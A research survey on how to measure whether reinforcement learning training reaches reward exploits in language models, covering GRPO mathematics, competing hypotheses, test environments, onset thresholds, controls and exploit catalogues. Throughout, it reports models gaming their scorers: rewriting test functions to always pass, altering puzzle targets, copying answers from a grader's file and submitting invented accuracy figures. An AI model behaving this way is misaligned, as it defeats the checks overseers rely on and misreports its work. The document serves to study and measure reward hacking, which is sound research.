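# Experimental designs for measuring how often training reaches reward exploits

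## What it means for an exploit to be narrow or broad

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a scorer (a program, a person or another model) gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. AI companies use this method to make language models better at programming, mathematics and long tasks with tools. A *reward exploit*, also called a reward hack, is behaviour that earns high reward through a flaw in the scorer, without doing the intended task. An *honest solution* earns its reward by doing the task.

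Researchers disagree about where exploits lie among a network's possible parameter settings. Some expect exploits to occupy isolated settings, surrounded by worse ones, that training seldom reaches. Others see no reason why exploiting should be rarer or more fragile than honest work. Both sides discuss how "common" exploits are, but the word covers several quantities that would be measured in quite different ways.

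### A model that can rewrite its own test

*Steering RL Training* describes a small, simple case. Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model with four billion parameters, writes Python solutions to medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The function run_tests() then checks each solution. The prompt names this function but doesn't mention changing it. Because of a flaw in the environment, any run_tests() defined in the submitted code replaces the real one. The model can therefore earn the reward for a correct answer either by solving the problem or by supplying a test that any answer passes.

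Before training, the model exploited the hole or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. The researchers then trained it for 200 steps. In every run they observed, exploiting answers outnumbered correct ones within about 80 to 100 steps. The trained models exploited the hole in about 79% of evaluation answers, compared with roughly 0% for models trained without the hole. Some of the fake tests returned immediately, some checked a few hardcoded answers, and others printed the test values without comparing them to anything. The paper *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes this environment and a medical one in which flattering the user earns part of the reward.

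A second coding project got the opposite result. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports on about 750 problems with 26 kinds of planted exploit, and on many variations of reinforcement learning with larger models from the same Qwen 3 family. The models learned to exploit very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. People can therefore cite the two projects to support opposite views of how common exploits are.

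### Policies, rewards and one training update

A *policy* is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of output $y$ given prompt $x$ and parameters $\theta$. A *rollout* is one sampled attempt at a task. For an agent that acts many times before the task ends, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) takes the whole sequence of states, observations and actions as the unit. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along that sequence, optionally with later rewards counting for less.

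The *proxy reward* $R$ is the score used in training, and the *true reward* $R^*$ is a hidden score of whether the model really did the task. In the LeetCode case, $R$ comes from whichever run_tests() is in use, while $R^*$ comes from the full set of LeetCode tests, which the submitted code cannot alter. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as a shift of probability towards outputs that score high on the proxy and worse on the true objective.

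A stricter definition goes back to Skalse and colleagues, and *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) restates it. Let $J(\pi)$ and $J^*(\pi)$ be the average proxy and true reward of a policy. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies with

$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi').$$

If the condition holds, a bad trade exists, but training may never make it. Training did make it in one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), where the share of answers that the scorer accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repeats moved the same way. Those runs began from a model whose accepted answers were already wrong 56.2% of the time, so they are evidence about how an exploit grows once it is common, but reveal little about how a model first finds one.

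All these experiments use GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. It samples a group of $n$ rollouts for the same prompt, scores them, and gives each an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the rollout's reward, $\bar r$ the group's mean and $s_r$ its standard deviation. The update then increases the average of $\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}A_i$ over the group, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the rollouts. Outputs with a positive advantage become more likely, the others less.

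Take a hard problem and eight rollouts. Seven are honest attempts that fail and get 0. One overwrites the test and gets 1. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.354, so the exploit has an advantage of $0.875/0.354 \approx 2.47$ and each honest failure has about $-0.35$. For groups of eight in which a share $q$ earns the reward, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give the general form $\sqrt{7(1-q)/(8q)}$. With five rewards out of eight the advantage drops to 0.72, and when all eight rollouts score the same there is no update at all. A lone success on a hard prompt gets the largest push, and the formula contains nothing but rewards, so the push is the same whether the success was honest or not. (A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division by $s_r$, which would leave the lone exploit with 0.875.)

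Training can therefore make an exploit more common only if the policy samples it and the scorer rewards it. In the LeetCode runs, if the batch size of 256 counts rollouts, the untrained model tried the exploit about once every four steps. Lyu and colleagues worked with a mathematics model and AI judges that accept strings such as a lone "{" as correct answers. Of 174,760 sampled responses, 19 belonged to any of the 14 families of such strings. At 256 rollouts per step, fewer than one step in thirty would include a rewarded exploit, even if the judge accepted every such string. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation within 300 steps until they deliberately raised these rates.

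### Volume, reach and persistence

The *parameter volume* of an exploit is the probability that parameters drawn at random give a policy that exploits:

$$V_\mu = \Pr_{\theta \sim \mu}\left[\,p(\theta) \ge c\,\right].$$

Here $p(\theta)$ is the policy's *propensity*, the probability that a single rollout contains the exploit, $c$ is a cut-off the experimenter picks, and $\mu$ is the distribution the parameters are drawn from. The definition does not involve training.

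The choice of $\mu$ matters a great deal. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) used the distribution that sets a network's weights before any training. They estimated a chance of about 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ of landing in the region around the trained Pythia 31M, a small language model, where networks behave almost exactly as it does. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) sampled from a narrow bell curve around pretrained weights and counted the draws that improved performance on a task by a given margin. Around large models, a substantial fraction did. Their distribution is closer to what reinforcement learning encounters when it starts from a pretrained model, although they measured gains in task score and did not look for exploits. The Pythia figure does not show that training is unlikely to reach a region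 with such a small volume, since ordinary training produced that network. If volume influences where training ends up, it must do so through ratios, such as the volume of exploiting policies over that of honest ones with similar reward.

The *reach rate* is a property of a training recipe. Repeat the recipe with different *seeds*, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, and count the share of runs in which the exploit has its *onset* within a stated budget, onset being the first step at which exploiting passes a threshold fixed in advance. *Steering RL Training* uses the step at which exploiting rollouts outnumber correct ones, and every observed run got there. But the project ran three seeds per setup, and a recipe that exploits in only half of its runs would still give three out of three one time in eight. (The hazard rate, the chance of onset in the next interval given that it has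 not yet happened, adds information about timing.)

*Persistence* describes how a network that already exploits responds to random noise $\epsilon$, scaled by $\sigma$, in its parameters $\theta^*$. The measure is the average propensity $\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[p(\theta^* + \sigma\epsilon)\right]$ as $\sigma$ grows. Enough noise breaks any network, so the result is meaningful only when compared with the same measurement for an honest solution.

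An exploit can have a low volume and still have a high reach rate, just as a bath empties through a small drain because its floor slopes. In Gan and Isola's description of small language models, settings that improve a task occupy a negligible fraction of the surrounding volume, so random guessing is hopeless and finding them requires a structured search such as gradient descent.

In the reverse case, an exploit is broad but training doesn't reach it. Suppose an AI judge accepts strings of random characters as correct answers. Networks with randomly drawn weights output something close to that, so the exploit's volume is near one under the distribution of untrained networks. But reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model that hardly ever writes gibberish. If gibberish never appears in a rollout, training can't reinforce it, however many networks would exploit the judge.

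Persistence can differ between networks that training reached equally well. Evolution strategies (ES) trains a network by repeatedly adding random noise to its weights, scoring each noisy copy, and moving the weights towards the copies that did well. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) compared simulated humanoids trained with ES to others trained with policy gradients, the family of methods that includes GRPO. Both kinds of network could walk, but the policy-gradient ones were significantly less robust to noise in their weights. A behaviour's fragility at the end of training is therefore poor evidence that training had trouble reaching it.

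### Three hypotheses

The *isolated* hypothesis holds that exploiting parameters form small regions that training seldom reaches. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that these regions are small. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, rewarding it only for short answers. With little or no penalty for drifting from the original model, GRPO sometimes produced nonsensical symbols instead of words. Evolution strategies (ES) reached about the same reward without doing this. Their explanation is that a hacked solution "usually does not have a high-quality solution distribution around it".

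*Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) writes the objective that ES maximizes as $\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[R(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\right]$, the average reward of noisy copies of the model. Suppose an exploit earns 1 but survives in only 1% of the copies, while an honest solution earns 0.8 and survives in 90%. If the broken copies earn nothing, the averages are 0.01 and 0.72, so ES would favor the honest solution, whereas a method that scores only the unperturbed parameters $\theta$ would favor the exploit.

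But comparing two training methods does not measure the reward around a hacked network, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that sampling could also explain the difference. GRPO samples every token at random, which gives it many chances to stumble on a hacking symbol, whereas their ES runs always took the most likely token. In the comments under *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, a forum post about the work, one reader agreed that ES favours wide regions but doubted that it would hack less in general. The reader argued that reward hacking is not a natural category for the model or the reward function, so there is little reason to expect it to have a characteristic sensitivity to noise. The reader suggested checking this by plotting reward against the size of the noise around hacking solutions.

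Researchers also haven't settled whether gradient methods avoid narrow regions. *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent* (2025) finds a bias towards flat regions in supervised learning, while *SGD Can Converge to Local Maxima* constructs problems on which stochastic gradient descent favours sharp minima over flat ones. Neither result is about reinforcement learning.

The *broad* hypothesis says that training often reaches exploits because they fill a large share of the high-reward parameters. Its best theoretical support is a proof by Elliott and colleagues that an idealized Bayesian learner concentrates on policies according to a trade-off between return and the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how fast the volume of nearly equally good parameters shrinks as the tolerance tightens. A lower LLC means a broader policy, and between two policies with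 the same return, the learner ends up with the broader one. We would expect the LeetCode result if real training behaves similarly and a one-line fake test is simpler to encode than a repertoire of algorithms, but both conditions need checking.

Under the *funnel* hypothesis, exploiting regions are small, but training still reaches them easily because the policy already samples the exploit occasionally and each reward makes the next sample more likely. The strongest evidence for this is an intervention by Lyu and colleagues, who planted exploit strings in the starting policy at different rates. In all 12 of their main runs with exploitation, the string with the highest *exposure* (propensity times the chance that the judge accepts it) took over first. This is direct evidence that sampling matters, but it does not show that the regions were small, because fine-tuning a model to produce a string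 also moves its weights, quite possibly to a point where a larger share of the nearby weight settings produce that string.

| Measurement | Isolated | Broad | Funnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed sweep | Few runs reach onset, at scattered times | Most runs reach onset, and changes to the starting policy matter little | Most runs reach onset if the starting policy samples the exploit, few if it does not |
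| Catalogue of exploits | Few finds, many of them seen in one run only | Many exploits, most of them recurring | The same few recur, roughly in order of exposure |
| Volume estimate | Small next to honest solutions of equal reward | As large as for honest solutions, or larger | Small next to honest solutions of equal reward |
| LLC | Higher for exploits | Equal or lower for exploits | Higher for exploits, and a poor guide to reach rate |
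| Weight perturbation | Exploits vanish at noise that honest solutions survive | Exploits survive at least as much noise | Exploits vanish at noise that honest solutions survive |

The isolated and funnel columns have the same entries for volume, the LLC and perturbation, so a purely geometric study cannot tell these exploits apart. A seed sweep cannot separate broad exploits from funnel exploits if it starts from a policy that already samples the exploit. An experimenter needs to measure both reach and breadth for the same exploits, preferably with a sweep that varies the starting propensity. The gibberish example, a large region that training does not visit, would be a fourth case. It looks just like an isolated exploit in a seed sweep, and only the volume estimate distinguishes the two.

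### What depends on the answer

Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation* argues that most objectives people write down for a powerful optimizer have their maximum at a "weird extreme". For example, if the objective is as many smiles as possible, the top-scoring outcome is a universe full of microscopic smiley faces. An exhaustive search, which scores every candidate and keeps the best, would find such an extreme however small the region it occupies. Training scores very few candidates; the LeetCode runs sampled 51,200 in total, at 256 rollouts per step. If the optimizer also finds only broad solutions, it will miss extreme exploits that an exhaustive search would find, and arguments about the maximum will overstate what training produces.

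Under the isolated hypothesis, that gap gives real protection, though more rollouts or better exploration would weaken it. Under the broad hypothesis, there is little protection, and closing one hole leaves many others that are easy to reach. Under the funnel hypothesis, safety depends on the starting policy. EleutherAI has suggested that a reward hacker is very unlikely if the hack rate is many orders of magnitude too low to yield one hack over all the completions in a run. At a rate of one in a billion, 51,200 rollouts would contain 0.00005 exploits on average. But such low rates are hard to estimate because so many different strings count as hacks, and a rate measured before training can rise during it.

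An exploit's breadth may also depend on model size. Gan and Isola found that, in models of up to 32 billion parameters, the density of weight settings near the pretrained weights that improve task performance rises steadily with model size. If exploits follow the same trend, one that is narrow in a small model could be broad in a large one.

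## Choosing an environment and defining the onset of an exploit

To measure how often training reaches an exploit, an experimenter needs an *environment* (a set of tasks, the prompts that present them, and a scorer) in which exploits can happen and can be counted. Many training environments don't meet both conditions. When a program compares the answer to a mathematics problem with a known answer, the proxy reward and the true reward are nearly the same, which leaves little to exploit. The large coding environments at AI companies have real flaws, but judging whether a model did the task can take a lot of work. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small environment that avoids both problems.

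### Two routes to the same reward

Countdown-Code uses a number puzzle in which the player combines given numbers, each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives two Python files, solution.py, which holds the numbers, the target and an empty slot for an expression, and test.py, which holds the function that checks the expression. The model returns edited versions of both files and gets a proxy reward of 1 if the check passes.

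One problem is to reach the target 57 using the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. An honest answer is 83 − 96/6 − 10. One trained model, Qwen2.5-3B, instead changed the target to 175 and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. Another, Qwen2.5-7B, left the expression blank and rewrote the check so that it always returns True. All three answers earn the full proxy reward. The true reward, which training never uses, tests the expression against the original numbers and target, so only the honest answer earns it.

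In any environment used for this question, the exploit and the intended solution should earn equal reward, since otherwise a model's preference may only reflect the difference in reward. The model must not have access to the check of true reward, and training must not use it. The experimenter needs an exploit detector and must compare its output with human labels. The policy must also be able to produce the exploit.

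That last condition is hard to judge in advance, as EleutherAI discovered with its environment, djinn. Each flawed checker in djinn is open to one kind of exploit, and a checker secure against all of them supplies the true reward. The easiest exploits require only a particular string in a comment. In one of the harder ones, the submitted code searches the calling program's memory for the expected answers. Every problem description contains a hint, presented as a log or a specification, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

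The Qwen 3 models that were slow to exploit had 8 and 14 billion parameters. They stayed slow whether EleutherAI used single attempts, repeated attempts with feedback, different mixes of exploits or different training settings. In EleutherAI's example run, the gap between the flawed checker's scores and the secure checker's grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward.

Inability is probably not the main reason some models rarely use exploits. EleutherAI fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. Both models found about 35% of the new exploits when the prompt told them to look for exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. It is therefore worth sampling a candidate policy with and without such an instruction before starting reinforcement learning.

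Other evidence also suggests that the choice of model matters. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that GPT-OSS and Olmo-3 models consistently used exploits in a UK AI Security Institute team's experiments on competition programming problems. But the tasks differed too, and the team's post, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, says that at least one Olmo model had first been fine-tuned on synthetic documents, which experimenters can use to introduce a model to exploits.

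### What planting an exploit buys and costs

An experimenter who cannot wait for an exploit to appear can plant one, either in the scorer or in the policy.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in the scorer. Their environment, CHERRL, covers open-ended tasks for which an AI judge scores each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second judge looks for one arbitrary feature, such as self-praise or certain words, and adds a bonus:

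$$R = J + \alpha b.$$

Here $J$ is the rubric score, $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main runs. The experimenter knows exactly what the flaw is and can track $J$ and $b$ separately, but the policy still has to find the flaw.

Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bias in six of eight combinations of bias and dataset, with onsets between step 68 and step 478. It never learned to add blessing phrases to instruction-following tasks or to use a fixed output format for health questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in those settings for the policy to find them by chance. In a separate test, they asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, and it succeeded 66% of the time for the format and at least 95% of the time for the others. In the one setting where the model did exploit the format bias, the behaviour spread unusually slowly.

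CHERRL meets the first two requirements only in part. The rubric judge is an AI model with its own biases, so $J$ is a proxy for true reward. The bonus is added to the rubric score, so a response can do the task well and still receive the bonus, whereas in the number puzzle the exploit has to replace the honest solution. A rising bonus is therefore weak evidence of an exploit in the strict sense unless the rubric score stalls or falls, as it did in the six runs.

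Khalifa and colleagues planted exploits in the policy through fine-tuning. When they trained eight models on Countdown-Code with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to exploit it. They then fine-tuned models on 15,599 worked solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model that had occasionally cheated when it couldn't solve a puzzle. About 190 of the solutions (1.2%) contained an exploit. After this fine-tuning and another round of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B exploited the test in 96% of its answers. The effect varied a lot between models. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

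Planting an exploit saves computing time, and the experimenter knows what to look for. The experimenter can also control the dose. Khalifa and colleagues kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them exploits. In all three small models they tried, exploiting took off later at the 5% dose than at the higher doses.

But a planted policy already samples the exploit, so the sweep measures how reliably training amplifies it and reveals little about how often training would discover it unaided. A high reach rate after planting fits the isolated hypothesis as well as the broad and funnel ones, because fine-tuning may have carried the parameters to the edge of a region that training would otherwise have missed. Planting also affects which exploit appears. The Qwen2.5-7B model, which had seen o4-mini's tricks, almost always rewrote the test. The Qwen2.5-3B model, which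 hadn't, changed the target in every exploit and never touched the test file. The two models differ in size as well, so this is suggestive rather than a clean comparison. (In defence of the method, nobody asked o4-mini to cheat. A company that trains on another model's outputs and keeps whatever passes the tests could plant exploits in the same way by accident.)

The overwritten-test environment in *Steering RL Training* is a better starting point for studying spontaneous discovery. *Steering RL Training* ruled out prompts and training examples that mention the exploit, and required the behaviour to be almost absent before training. It also avoided wrong hints and faulty tests, which can leave a model unsure what the user wants. The related paper *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* offers three environments in which Qwen3-4B learns to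 exploit: this one, a medical chat and a biography-writing task.

### Counting exploits

A simple detector counts a rollout as an exploit if it earns the proxy reward but not the true reward. This works in Countdown-Code because a wrong answer can pass only if the model has edited a file. In djinn, the detector produced false positives because some of the flawed checkers had too few tests. Genuine but buggy solutions passed these checkers but failed the secure one, and they made up many of the "hacks" in EleutherAI's early runs.

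When Khalifa and colleagues tested their trained models on ordinary programming problems, they also had to separate exploits from bugs, and used a language model, gpt-5-nano, to do it. Its labels matched human ones in 75% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the problem set. That agreement is high enough to detect a rise in exploits from 3% to 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, as happened with one model. But it is far too low to date an onset at 2%, since the detector's mistakes could outnumber the exploits. The measured rate also depends on the denominator. If 20 of 100 rollouts pass and 5 of those are exploits, the rate is 25% of passing solutions but 5% of all rollouts.

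Lyu and colleagues could use fixed rules to detect exploits because the exploits were recognizable strings. Two people labelled 150 responses without seeing the detectors' output, and the detectors' labels matched theirs on all 150. A random sample of that size could still show no errors if the true error rate were about 2%. The detectors also flagged none of 12,500 reference solutions, which puts a much tighter limit on false alarms, at least for textbook-style answers. In CHERRL, five authors labelled 120 responses by hand and gave the same label in 85% of pairwise comparisons. This shows that people can agree on what the exploit looks like, but it doesn't by itself validate the automatic rules.

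Detectors for known exploits miss unknown ones. A sensible precaution is to track the share of rollouts that earn the proxy reward, fail the true check and trigger no detector, and to read a sample of them. Lyu and colleagues included such cases in their 150. A fixed rule can also miss variants of a known exploit, and the fake tests in *Steering RL Training* took various forms. During evaluation, the paper varied the name of the test function to make sure that the model had learned more than to write one particular name.

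Some rollouts solve the problem and tamper with the test anyway. After training in the *Steering RL Training* environment, these made up 14% of evaluation answers, and another 79% tampered and passed only their own test. The exploit rate is therefore 93% if correct solutions that tamper count as exploits, and 79% if they don't. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses a very similar environment but defines an exploit differently.

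| What the rollout does | Countdown-Code | *Steering RL Training* | SimHack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampers and passes without solving the task | Exploit | Exploit | Exploit |
| Tampers and solves the task | Not an exploit | Correct, with an attempted exploit | Exploit, if the new test is harmful |
| Tampers but fails the test | Not an exploit | Attempted exploit | Exploit, if the new test is harmful |

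In SimHack, a model-written test is harmful if it passes a trivial placeholder, rejects the reference solution or is strictly weaker than the real tests. The real tests typically include dozens of cases, so a model that solves the problem and adds three sensible tests of its own might well count as an exploiter. To measure how often training reaches exploits, it seems best to record tampering, proxy reward and true reward separately for each rollout, so that readers can apply either definition afterwards.

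Attempts and successes can also follow different courses over training. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models permission to overwrite the tests for LeetCode problems. A large fraction of rollouts tried this from the first step, but most failed because the models wrote new tests that their own solutions couldn't pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly went back to attempting the problems. They then returned to overwriting the tests, this time with ones that only printed something and always passed. All five seeds of both models followed this pattern. Onset is at step 0 if attempts count, but around step 25 if only successes count.

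A detector that looks for intent would give yet another onset date. In EleutherAI's follow-up experiments, which used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, most early exploits looked accidental. At one early checkpoint, the reasoning before 62.5% of the 56 exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". Later in training, this was true of 16.7% of 192 exploits. A detector that searched only the reasoning for such words would miss most of the period in which the behaviour first appeared.

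### Three definitions of onset

After defining the exploit rate, the experimenter chooses the threshold that counts as onset. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) uses the point at which exploits exceed 2% of episodes (rollouts). Lyu and colleagues test the policy on 200 outputs every 10 steps, and define onset as the first of two consecutive evaluations with an exploit rate at least 5 percentage points above the starting rate. In SimHack, onset is the first step at which at least half of all rollouts are exploits.

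Here is an invented run, measured every 10 steps:

| Step | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits (%) | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 31 | 48 | 64 |

The 2% rule puts onset at step 20. The 5-point rule requires the rate to reach 6% twice in a row. The rate reaches 6% at step 50 but falls below it at step 60, so onset is at step 70, confirmed at step 80. The half-of-rollouts rule puts onset at step 110. With a budget of 100 steps, this run would count as reaching the exploit under the first two rules and as censored under the third, so the choice of rule can change the reach rate as well as the timing.

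*Steering RL Training* defines onset by comparing exploits with correct answers, so onset depends on how hard the tasks are. If 25% of the rollouts in the invented run were correct throughout, exploits would overtake correct answers at step 90. If the tasks were harder and only 10% were correct, the same exploit curve would put onset at step 80.

Low thresholds detect an exploit early, but noise can trigger them. Suppose a policy exploits in a constant 1% of its rollouts, and each step has 256 independent rollouts. Six exploits in one step are enough to exceed 2%, which happens by chance in about 4.5% of steps, so a 100-step run has a 99% chance of showing a false onset. The 5-point rule almost never produces one. With a measured starting rate of 1%, it requires at least 12 exploits among 200 outputs in two consecutive evaluations, and the chance of that many in a single evaluation is about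 one in a million. However, it can date an onset at best to within the 10 steps between evaluations.

High thresholds avoid false alarms but can miss an exploit that settles at a moderate level. In the dose experiment on Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at exploiting in about 19% of its answers when 5% of its fine-tuning examples were exploits. A sweep that required exploits in half of rollouts would record that run as never reaching the exploit.

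CHERRL's procedure shows how much the measured onset can depend on the chosen thresholds. An onset requires both a gap between the proxy and rubric scores and a minimum share of high-scoring responses with the planted feature. Wang and colleagues apply 12 pairs of thresholds, take the most common result as the onset, and also report the earliest and latest. The results range only from step 91 to step 95 for biased wording on health questions, so the choice of thresholds hardly matters there, but from step 301 to step 443 for the format bias on instruction-following tasks. In a seed sweep, I would fix a sustained rise as the main definition before training starts and also report results under the other definitions.

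### Positive and negative controls

If no run in a sweep exploits anything, exploits may be hard to reach, the training may have been too short, or the detector may be broken. A *positive control* helps separate these explanations by making the exploit as easy as possible. Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepts every answer not written in the required box. The policy began exploiting it at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. This shows that their training and detection worked, but even this easy exploit took half of the 300-step budget to appear, so a subtler one that doesn't appear within 300 steps may just need longer training.

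In EleutherAI's reinforcement learning runs, the Qwen models learned to exploit when the prompt told them to look for exploits. This was close to a positive control because it showed that the training setup could teach the behaviour, so an inadequate setup can't explain why the models learned slowly without that instruction.

*Negative controls* remove something the exploit should need. *Steering RL Training* trained some models without the flaw. A high exploit rate in those models would have meant that the detector was counting something other than a response to the flaw. Lyu and colleagues trained against a judge called xVerify, which accepted each of their exploit strings on at most 0.4% of problems, and saw no onset in any of those runs.

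If the experimenter planted the exploit, a second control should repeat the training without planting it. Khalifa and colleagues deleted the exploiting examples from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B. Exploiting stayed near zero and the true reward rose to about 0.78, so the small share of bad examples caused the 96%. Lyu and colleagues compared three runs without planted strings to three matched runs with them, and only the runs with planted strings reached onset. With only six runs, a split this complete would occur by chance one time in 20.

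A control is most informative when it differs from the main run in only one way. In its follow-up, EleutherAI tried to predict which exploits would eventually exceed 10% of a model's outputs, and its best method separated positive from negative cases perfectly. But most of the negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data that differed in style, format and content. EleutherAI warned that the task was probably too easy, because the method may only have had to recognize which model had trained on exploits.

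## Cataloguing the distinct exploits in an environment

A run that passes the onset threshold may have found any of several exploits, so the meaning of a reach rate depends on how many are available. Suppose an environment has 40 exploits, and training has an independent 5% chance of reaching each within its budget. A sweep that checks for one particular exploit would find it in about 5% of runs, which fits the isolated hypothesis, but $1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 87\%$ of runs would reach at least one. Volumes also add if the regions don't overlap, so exploits that are each much smaller than the honest solution can together be larger than it.

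An environment with a single exploit that training reaches in 87% of runs would have the same overall reach rate as the environment with 40 exploits. But fixing the single exploit would lower the rate to zero, whereas fixing one of the 40 would lower it only to 86%.

### When two exploits count as one

The number of distinct exploits depends on the rule for telling them apart. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful test case, a task that requires agents to set up a virtual display, a screen that exists only in software, so that a command called xrandr lists three resolutions. Agents passed the tests without a working display in three ways. Some built empty packages with the names of the required drivers, some started a dummy process that looked like the display server, and others replaced xrandr with a script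 that prints the three resolutions. Suppose also that one agent wrote its fake xrandr as a shell script and another as a Python program.

| Rule | Two exploits are the same if | Count here |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | they rely on the same weakness in the scoring | 1 (the tests trust what the agent's own machine reports) |
| Fix | the same repair stops both | 3 |
| Code pattern | the code does the same thing in the same way | 4 |

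Zhong and colleagues point out that checking whether xrandr is genuine leaves the other routes open, which is why the count is three. But a more ambitious repair, such as inspecting the display from outside the machine, might stop all three at once. To get a stable count, the experimenter should use the narrowest repair that stops an exploit and still lets honest solutions pass. Honest solutions must pass because a scorer that rejected everything would stop every exploit, and the count would always be one.

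The rules don't always conflict in this way. The fake tests in the LeetCode environment used at least three code patterns, but all relied on one flaw, and preventing submissions from replacing run_tests() would stop them all.

People can apply the fix rule fairly consistently. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked two annotators whether a strategy exploited the loophole that a given patch closes. The annotators agreed on 83 of 100 pairs, and an AI judge matched the final labels on 93. So a catalogue of a few dozen exploits will probably contain some mistaken merges and splits.

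For a study of reach, the fix rule seems the best default because it identifies what to block in a follow-up experiment. Recording the code pattern is still useful, since training may reach two variants of one exploit at very different rates. In the audit of AI judges by Lyu and colleagues, a judge's acceptance rate for one string differed from the average for its family by as much as 67 percentage points. Broad categories lose too much of this detail. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset of 3,632 exploiting attempts by agents, puts 2,243 of them in a category called "hollow-implementation", a label that doesn't show how many distinct exploits they include.

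### Two catalogues of finished agents

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models from four companies a sandbox with a command line, Python and access to files. The tasks included analysing server logs and making programs faster. Software recorded each command and file access, and fixed rules sorted suspicious events into six categories:

- leakage, such as reading an answer file left near the task
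- tampering with the evaluation
- sequence manipulation, which means faking or skipping required steps
- exploiting the program that parses the output, or a proxy measurement
- special-casing the visible checks
- disrupting the evaluation

In one leakage case, OpenAI's o3 had to extract identifiers from a 50 MB log, which takes about eight tool calls without the exploit. It found the grader's index file and copied the answers in two calls. In a case of sequence manipulation, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the submission checker, found that it never loads the trained model, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty model file.

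Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Sequence manipulation was the most common category, at 31% of exploits. Thaman chose the six categories, so their number is little evidence of how many exploits the tasks contain. The rules may also miss new kinds of exploit. Thaman checked 50 unflagged runs by hand and found no exploits, but the miss rate could still be as high as about 6%. The overall exploit rate was only 6.5%, so the true rate could be nearly twice as high.

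Thaman also tested four repairs separately. Restricting file access reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 4.1%, randomizing intermediate outputs to 5.2%, protecting the evaluation's files and parser to 3.8%, and verifying each step to 4.4%. All four together reduced it to 0.8%. The separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, which is more than the original 6.5, so more than one repair must work against some exploits. A catalogue based on the fix rule should therefore list every repair known to stop each exploit, or the count may depend on which repair someone tried first.

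Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, built their catalogue from existing records. They selected 456 trajectories, complete records of an agent's attempt at a task, from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks. Three annotators reviewed each one. They found reward hacking in 314 trajectories and divided it into 419 exploit episodes. Repeated attempts through the same channel counted as one episode, while a causally independent route counted as another. Eighty trajectories contained more than one episode. (The 314 make up 69% of the sample, but because Zheng and colleagues selected the trajectories, this is not an estimate of how often agents hack.)

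Many episodes were chains in which one weakness gave access to another. Zheng and colleagues classify each link by what went wrong, such as the agent seeing hidden information or controlling the evaluator's files. Control of those files led to a score that came from a source the agent could write to in 24 episodes, and to a failed or skipped check counting as a pass in 21. In another 13, the agent slipped undeclared material into the scoring process, which also led to a failure counting as a pass.

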